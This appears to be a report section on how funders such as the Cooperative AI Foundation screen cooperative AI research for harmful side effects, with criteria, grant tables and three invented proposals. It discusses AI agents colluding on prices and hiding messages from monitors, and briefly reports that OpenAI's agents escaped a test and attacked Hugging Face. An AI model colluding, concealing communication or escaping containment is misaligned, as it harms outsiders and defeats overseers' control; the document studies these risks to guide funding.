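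The evidence supports her on understanding and negotiation. Meta built Cicero, and Microsoft's researchers trained their negotiators with shopping and scheduling agents in mind. Critch observed that advertisers have always had reason to model people's preferences. The game experiments also needed little specialised knowledge about cooperation, since the main reward was winning.

Her argument is less convincing for commitment. Companies will want other people to trust their agents, but there is little sign of research on whether an agent keeps its promises in new settings. Her argument may be weaker still for propensities. Hua and colleagues wanted agents that reveal less and hold out longer because this serves the agents' principals, so commercial work may make agents less accommodating. Companies have little reason to study which tendencies also benefit the other side, so cooperation researchers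 can't rely on them to do it.

Tilli's argument is also about whether others will develop a skill, but a project's counterfactual effect depends on how much sooner it makes the skill arrive. The argument is a much stronger reason to study dangerous skills that already exist than to build new ones early.

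## How funders screen cooperative AI projects

A funder has to judge a project's side effects before the work begins, often from a few pages of text. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures, has published its funding criteria and exclusions, along with an account of its grant programme's disappointing first year.

### From a short proposal to a decision

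The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* requires applicants to first submit a pre-proposal of up to two pages, with an estimated budget and project length. Staff and outside reviewers choose a small number of these and invite full proposals. Applicants rejected at this stage should not expect an explanation. Those invited receive detailed comments on both proposals, and can reply and revise before the Foundation decides.

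In 2024, senior researchers from outside the Cooperative AI Foundation made the final recommendations to its trustees. The foundation found that these advisers had other priorities, that different people took part in each round, and that nobody was directly accountable for the decisions. Its staff now make the recommendations, but the advisers still review the shortlist and the final choices, and can recommend something different.

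The exchange with reviewers is a good time to address side effects. For example, a team that planned to publish a training environment could agree to publish only its findings. A two-page pre-proposal has little room for such details, so reviewers probably judge most pre-proposals on other grounds.

The Foundation has also decided to reject unpromising applications sooner, accepting that it will lose some good ones. That is reasonable for a funder short of staff. Another funder can still support a good project it wrongly rejects, but nobody can withdraw a harmful method after publication.

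In late 2025 the Foundation's trustees included researchers from Google DeepMind and an executive from Microsoft, and its advisers included a researcher from OpenAI. They have a good idea of what companies are about to build, which helps in judging whether a project would happen anyway, but they also work for companies that could use the results. When an adviser or affiliate of the Foundation applies for a grant, outside reviewers play an important part in assessing the application. This safeguard doesn't address whether a trustee's or adviser's employer might benefit from the research.

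### The five criteria

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* lists five, summarised here.

| Criterion | What reviewers ask |
|---|---|
| Impact | How much would the results matter to society if the project succeeded? |
| Tractability | Is the problem solvable, and can this team solve it? |
| Neglectedness | How likely is it that very similar work would happen soon without the grant? |
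| Risk | Could the project do harm, and does the team manage that risk properly? |
| Cost-effectiveness | Does the budget suit the work, and are overheads low? |

To assess risk, reviewers ask whether a project "might have harmful consequences, such as contributing to development of more dangerous systems". They then ask, "Are such risks appropriately managed?"

The phrase "more dangerous systems" does not fully cover acceleration or collusion. A project that brings the same system forward by a month leaves one month less to prepare, but does not make the system more dangerous. Pricing agents that collude harm customers, but few people would call them dangerous. Since the phrase is only an example, reviewers can count these harms anyway, or overlook them.

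Almost any useful project might do some harm, so a reviewer also has to estimate how much. The Foundation offers no scale for this, and its criteria don't require the measurements of side effects that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended.

The Foundation doesn't publish weights for the five criteria or a minimum score for risk, so outsiders can't tell whether it would accept more risk from a very important project than from a modest one.

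Projects with significant commercial potential tend to score badly on neglectedness, because the Foundation wants value for money and such research can usually find other funding. This keeps the Foundation away from much of the work that AI companies would adopt fastest, but it probably does little to limit acceleration. In the earlier estimates, a commercially obvious method brought powerful AI forward by almost as much as a neglected one.

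### Rules for AI–AI cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 funding call gave highest priority to evaluating the capabilities and propensities that bear on cooperation. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities (High Priority)* asks for definitions and measurements that distinguish desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. It also invites research on whether researchers can advance the beneficial capabilities separately, which the foundation's own policy of differential progress assumes.

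For research on incentives, the Cooperative AI Foundation requires methods that suit self-interested agents. It doesn't expect to fund projects in which agents share rewards, or in which someone has to control the design or training of every agent. Its stated reason is that it believes the most important failures of cooperation happen when agents have different objectives.

This rule excludes much of the research on teams of coding agents, the AI–AI work that could most directly speed up AI progress. But the Foundation does not cite the risk of acceleration as its reason for the rule. If it came to believe that failures among agents with a shared goal were equally serious, its stated reason would no longer apply, even though the risk of acceleration would be the same.

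The Foundation flags two methods as potentially dual-use. One is opponent shaping, in which an agent steers what another agent learns. The other is peer incentives, in which agents reward or punish each other directly. For example, a hospital's agent could discourage hoarding by refusing to lend medicine to a hospital that had hoarded its own. But it could also extract an unfair price by threatening not to lend.

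The Foundation will not fund work on these methods if it thinks the added risk outweighs the benefit. This rule is more definite than the general risk criterion because reviewers must weigh the risk against the benefit and reject the work if the risk is greater, though they still have to estimate both.

The rules on collusion contain no such warning. The Cooperative AI Foundation would like ways to detect hidden messages between agents and to restrict their communication, as well as general results on what makes collusion easier. It is unlikely to fund a study that only shows a correlation in one setting, so another experiment with two simulated sellers would need to support wider conclusions. It is particularly interested in an ambitious benchmark of agents' ability and tendency to collude. Such a benchmark would help people check agents before deployment, but someone could also use it to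 train agents to collude better.

### Rules for work that involves people

For AI-mediated cooperation, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation* sets two main conditions. The AI system must deal directly with the conflict of interests, so a program that only summarises what each side wrote would not qualify. The conflict must also matter a great deal, as in climate change, war, large-scale democracy or the design of institutions for a society with many AI agents.

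The Foundation does not expect to support work on making markets or companies more efficient, or on social media or self-driving cars, unless the work uses them to test ideas that apply elsewhere. It encourages teams to involve experts and future users, and likes to see comparisons with how well people do without the tool.

These conditions would exclude software like RealPage's because of its commercial value and purpose, not its alleged effect on tenants. However, applicants must explain what they count as a beneficial outcome. A reviewer can use that explanation to ask about people outside the negotiation, although the rules don't require applicants to identify them.

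The Foundation does not expect to fund work on cooperation between an individual person and an AI system. It is interested in problems with several AI agents, or with several people and at least one AI agent. It generally won't consider research on aligning one AI agent with one person, although it accepts that they are technically two agents.

The Foundation excludes human–AI teaming because it is outside the Foundation's scope. The Foundation does not claim that teaming would speed up AI progress more than the other kinds of research, so the exclusion is not evidence about which kind is riskiest. Making a teaming project safer would not make it eligible.

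### What the Foundation has funded

In 2024 the Foundation approved three grants worth about £660,000 in total, less than half of what it had budgeted. Another two projects, worth about £170,000 together, still needed revisions in December. A large majority of applications were out of scope, and none was approved without conditions or revisions. The Foundation blamed this partly on its own failure to explain what it wanted, and wrote narrower rules for 2025.

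The Foundation's account of the year describes problems with scope, quality and staff time, but doesn't mention rejecting any proposal as too risky. Such cases may exist, since funders rarely discuss individual rejections in public, so nobody outside the Foundation can tell how often the risk criterion has changed a decision.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's published grants give some idea of what it chooses to fund. It had listed 12 by December 2024. In July 2025 it described five more and mentioned four others without naming them.

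The table sorts these 17 grants by whose cooperation each project mainly studies, according to the project's summary. A project counts as AI–AI cooperation if its main subject is how AI agents treat each other, even if people take part in the experiments. Projects about model traits that could matter with any partner have their own category. The table stops in July 2025, so it doesn't cover the four unnamed grants or the list update that the Cooperative AI Foundation dates to April 2026.

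| Kind | Project | Institution | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI–AI** | Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | Carnegie Mellon University | $500,000 |
| | Machine learning in multi-agent settings | University of Oxford | £166,370 |
| | Melting Pot contest | MIT | $134,175 |
| | Scaling opponent shaping | University College London | £10,000 |
| | Intention in cooperative AI | Cornell University | $123,682 |
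| | How groups of agents learn to cooperate | University of Bonn | €172,000 |
| | Leaders that promote cooperation among agents | Harvard University | $140,000 |
| | How people judge agents that help or hinder | Stanford University | $500,000 |
| | Measuring cooperation among competing algorithms | University of Michigan | $347,424 |
| | Norms among self-interested agents | University of Washington | $293,574 |
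| | Adapting quickly to new teams | New York University | $150,974 |
| | Risks of agent interaction to peace and security | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | SEK 373,000 |
| **Human–AI** | Cooperation and negotiation in language models | University of Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 |
| **AI-mediated** | Combining the preferences of a group | Harvard University | $233,264 |
| | Humanitarian negotiation | Harvard University | $213,707 |
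| **Traits of a model** | Goals such as spite | Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 |
| | Coercive capabilities | Uppsala University | SEK 639,830 |

Twelve of the 17 grants concern cooperation among AIs. This may reflect who applied as much as what the Foundation prefers, and it doesn't mean the Foundation considers this kind of research the safest.

The human–AI project fits only partly. It builds a benchmark in which language models converse with people, but the benchmark measures skills like negotiation and deception rather than how well a person and an assistant work together. The project also started before the 2025 rules. None of the 17 grants funded ordinary teaming, in which one person and one assistant share a task.

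Some of the projects could improve agents as well as help people understand them. New York University's project, for example, is meant to help agents adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners. This ability would be useful in a commercial assistant, but it could also help one company's pricing agent collude with another's. The researchers plan to test whether exploitative partners can take advantage of their agents, but their published summary does not mention testing for harm to outsiders.

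The Cooperative AI Foundation also supports students through its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, which takes applications until 20 December 2026. The fellowship offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, but no living stipend. That would pay for only small experiments, so any side effects would come mainly from the ideas that students publish.

### The 2026 joint call

In June 2026 the Foundation announced a funding call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British research funding agency, with support from Google.org, Google's charitable arm. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), the call is worth up to $10 million, more than ten times what the Foundation awarded in 2024. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) limits each grant to $1 million.

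Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, lists eight considerations: fit with the research agenda, scientific quality, potential impact, "philanthropic fit", feasibility, the team, cost, and any requirements of the particular funder. Philanthropic fit means that some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes companies unlikely to solve the problem. This resembles neglectedness, but applicants also have to explain why companies won't do the work.

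The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes some risky projects from the start, although risk is not one of the eight considerations. It rules out work aimed mainly at making agents more capable, "including their general cooperative capabilities", unless the work has a clear safety motivation. A project whose main result is a better-performing system, with safety analysis added afterwards, is out of scope "regardless of framing".

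This is stricter than the Foundation's 2025 criteria, under which reviewers could weigh such a project's risk against its merits. But eligibility depends on a project's purpose rather than its effects. Suppose two teams want to build the same simulated marketplace, one to make agents better traders and the other to study how their trading goes wrong. Only the second team would be eligible, although a company could train its agents in either marketplace. Reviewers could still object under "potential impact", but the listed criteria don't require them to consider the harm.

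The call also excludes AI tools that help people cooperate, work on the safety of a single agent, and solutions that depend on one principal controlling all the agents. This leaves mainly cooperation among AI agents with different principals. The partners say they excluded some topics because other programmes cover them, some because they concern individual agents, and others because they are not technical enough, but they don't claim that mediation tools are more dangerous.

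Another excluded topic is inequality between people whose agents differ in ability. This exclusion would probably rule out a project to help the employees in Anthropic's marketplace who didn't know the weaker model was representing them, even though their losses came directly from interactions between agents.

Much of the agenda depends on testbeds, simulated settings for studying groups of agents. Schmidt Sciences wants these to include the most advanced models, with realistic tools, memory and economic limits. They must also be safe and secure, so that researchers can study dangerous group behaviour while keeping it contained. This is a practical concern, because a month after the call opened, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

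However, containing the agents would not prevent acceleration. The testbeds also have to be reproducible so that researchers can compare methods, and a company could train agents in any testbed that outsiders can run. Realism adds to the problem, because a finding about the latest models using ordinary business software might reach a product within weeks, while one about agents in a two-player matrix game may never reach one. But a safety test on unrealistic agents could easily miss important dangers.

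The partners expect to announce the awards in autumn 2026, but as of early October the Foundation's blog listed none. The winning projects should show more clearly how strictly the partners apply their exclusion of capability work.

### Other funders

The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security covers a wider range of work than the joint call. It invites projects on preventing collusion and manipulation, on agents that find and enforce mutually beneficial deals, and on AI tools that help groups make decisions. The institute awards $4.5–5.5 million a year, typically in grants of between $10,000 and a little over $300,000. Companies may apply but have to explain why they need a grant.

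Foresight prioritises projects with strong safeguards against collusion and deception. It also favours designs that protect vulnerable participants and stop anyone from gaining too much influence. These priorities address some of the risks directly, but people who don't take part can also be at risk, as in the earlier dam example.

Foresight is less wary of capability research. One of its past grants paid for game environments intended for "both safety and capabilities research". Under the joint call, the capability part could be a reason to reject such a project. Foresight also promotes open-source protocols, which let outsiders inspect how agents interact but can also be copied by colluders.

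ARIA accepts applications to its *Scaling Trust* programme at any time and reviews them every quarter. It expects to support only a few projects through this route and may support none in a given round. The programme's thesis is that agents need a secure way to make contracts on a large scale without intermediaries.

That could let agents make useful agreements when they have no reason to trust each other. But an intermediary can refuse to enforce a contract that harms someone else, such as the one that made Ann's threat against Bob credible. A system without intermediaries would need another way to stop such contracts.

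General AI safety funders tend to select projects by the danger they address, not by who cooperates with whom. The AI Safety Fund, for example, asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, evaluating AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grantees who received more than $5 million in total, including one working on decentralised oversight of networks of agents. Cooperation research therefore competes for funding with work on biological weapons, and funders don't need to rank the three kinds of cooperation.

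### Three invented proposals

Three imaginary proposals show how much depends on the reviewer. The first concerns cooperation among AIs. Several hospitals each have an AI agent that manages their blood supply. Each hospital wants to borrow blood in a shortage but keep its own reserve. A team asks for £150,000 to design commitments that bind each agent to lend blood if the others do the same.

In the second, on human–AI teaming, a team asks for £100,000 to find out how a coding assistant can show a programmer when to overrule it. In the third, on AI-mediated cooperation, a team asks for £250,000 to build a mediator for countries that share a river and test it with retired water negotiators.

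Suppose a reviewer gives each proposal 1 to 5 points on each criterion. More points are always better, so a high score for risk means the risk is low.

| | Blood supplies | Overruling an assistant | River mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Tractability | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Neglectedness | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Risk | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cost-effectiveness | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **18** | **18** | **18** |
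| **Total if risk counts double** | **20** | **21** | **22** |
| **Total if tractability counts double** | **22** | **22** | **20** |

The three proposals tie if all criteria have equal weight. A reviewer who counts risk double would choose the mediator, while one who counts tractability double would rank it last. Another might refuse any project with a risk score below 3, which would rule out the blood project. All of these approaches are compatible with the Foundation's published criteria.

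The Foundation would probably reject the second proposal before adding up its points, because it involves only one person and one assistant. The scores for the other two would depend on questions that reasonable reviewers could answer differently.

For the blood project, they would disagree mainly about how widely the method would spread. If it works only for hospitals that have all agreed to take part, it could do little harm. But if the same code can bind any agents to any promise, sellers could use it to keep prices high. The Foundation classes commitments between agents under peer incentives, so it would refuse the project if it thought the risk outweighed the benefit. During the exchange with reviewers, the team could offer to keep the general-purpose code private and to test whether simulated sellers can misuse the method.

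A reviewer might also expect a software company to sell something similar soon. The neglectedness score should then fall, perhaps from 4 to 2. But the project would be responsible for less of the harm, so its risk score might rise from 2 to 4, leaving the total at 18.

Reviewers of the overruling project might disagree about whether its main effect would be good or bad, since it could both speed up AI research and improve human oversight. A reviewer worried mostly about acceleration would give the project a low score for risk, while one worried mostly about poor oversight would give it a high score for impact.

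The mediator's impact depends on whether governments would use it. Preventing a war over water would be worth far more than £250,000, but ministers might refuse to allow a computer program in the talks. A trial with retired negotiators may not show whether ministers would accept it, because retired negotiators have nothing to lose. The mediator's risk depends partly on who takes part, and the team could reduce it by giving downstream fishing towns a representative.

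Reviewers should also ask how the team will test the mediator before the trial. If the team builds a simulator that automatically scores every agreement, a company could use it to train negotiating agents. That possibility might lower the risk score from 4 to 2 and the total to 16, even though the finished mediator would be the same.

Other funders could reach different decisions. The joint call could accept the blood project if the team used advanced models and tested a whole network of hospitals. It would exclude the mediator, but that project fits Foresight's interest in group decisions. A general AI safety funder might support the overruling project as research on oversight.

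Having several funders gives both good and harmful projects more chances to get funded. Suppose three funders each have an 80% chance of recognising and rejecting a harmful project. If they judge independently, all three reject it only 51% of the time (0.8³), so it gets funded almost half the time. Funders could reduce the chance of this by telling each other why they turned a project down.
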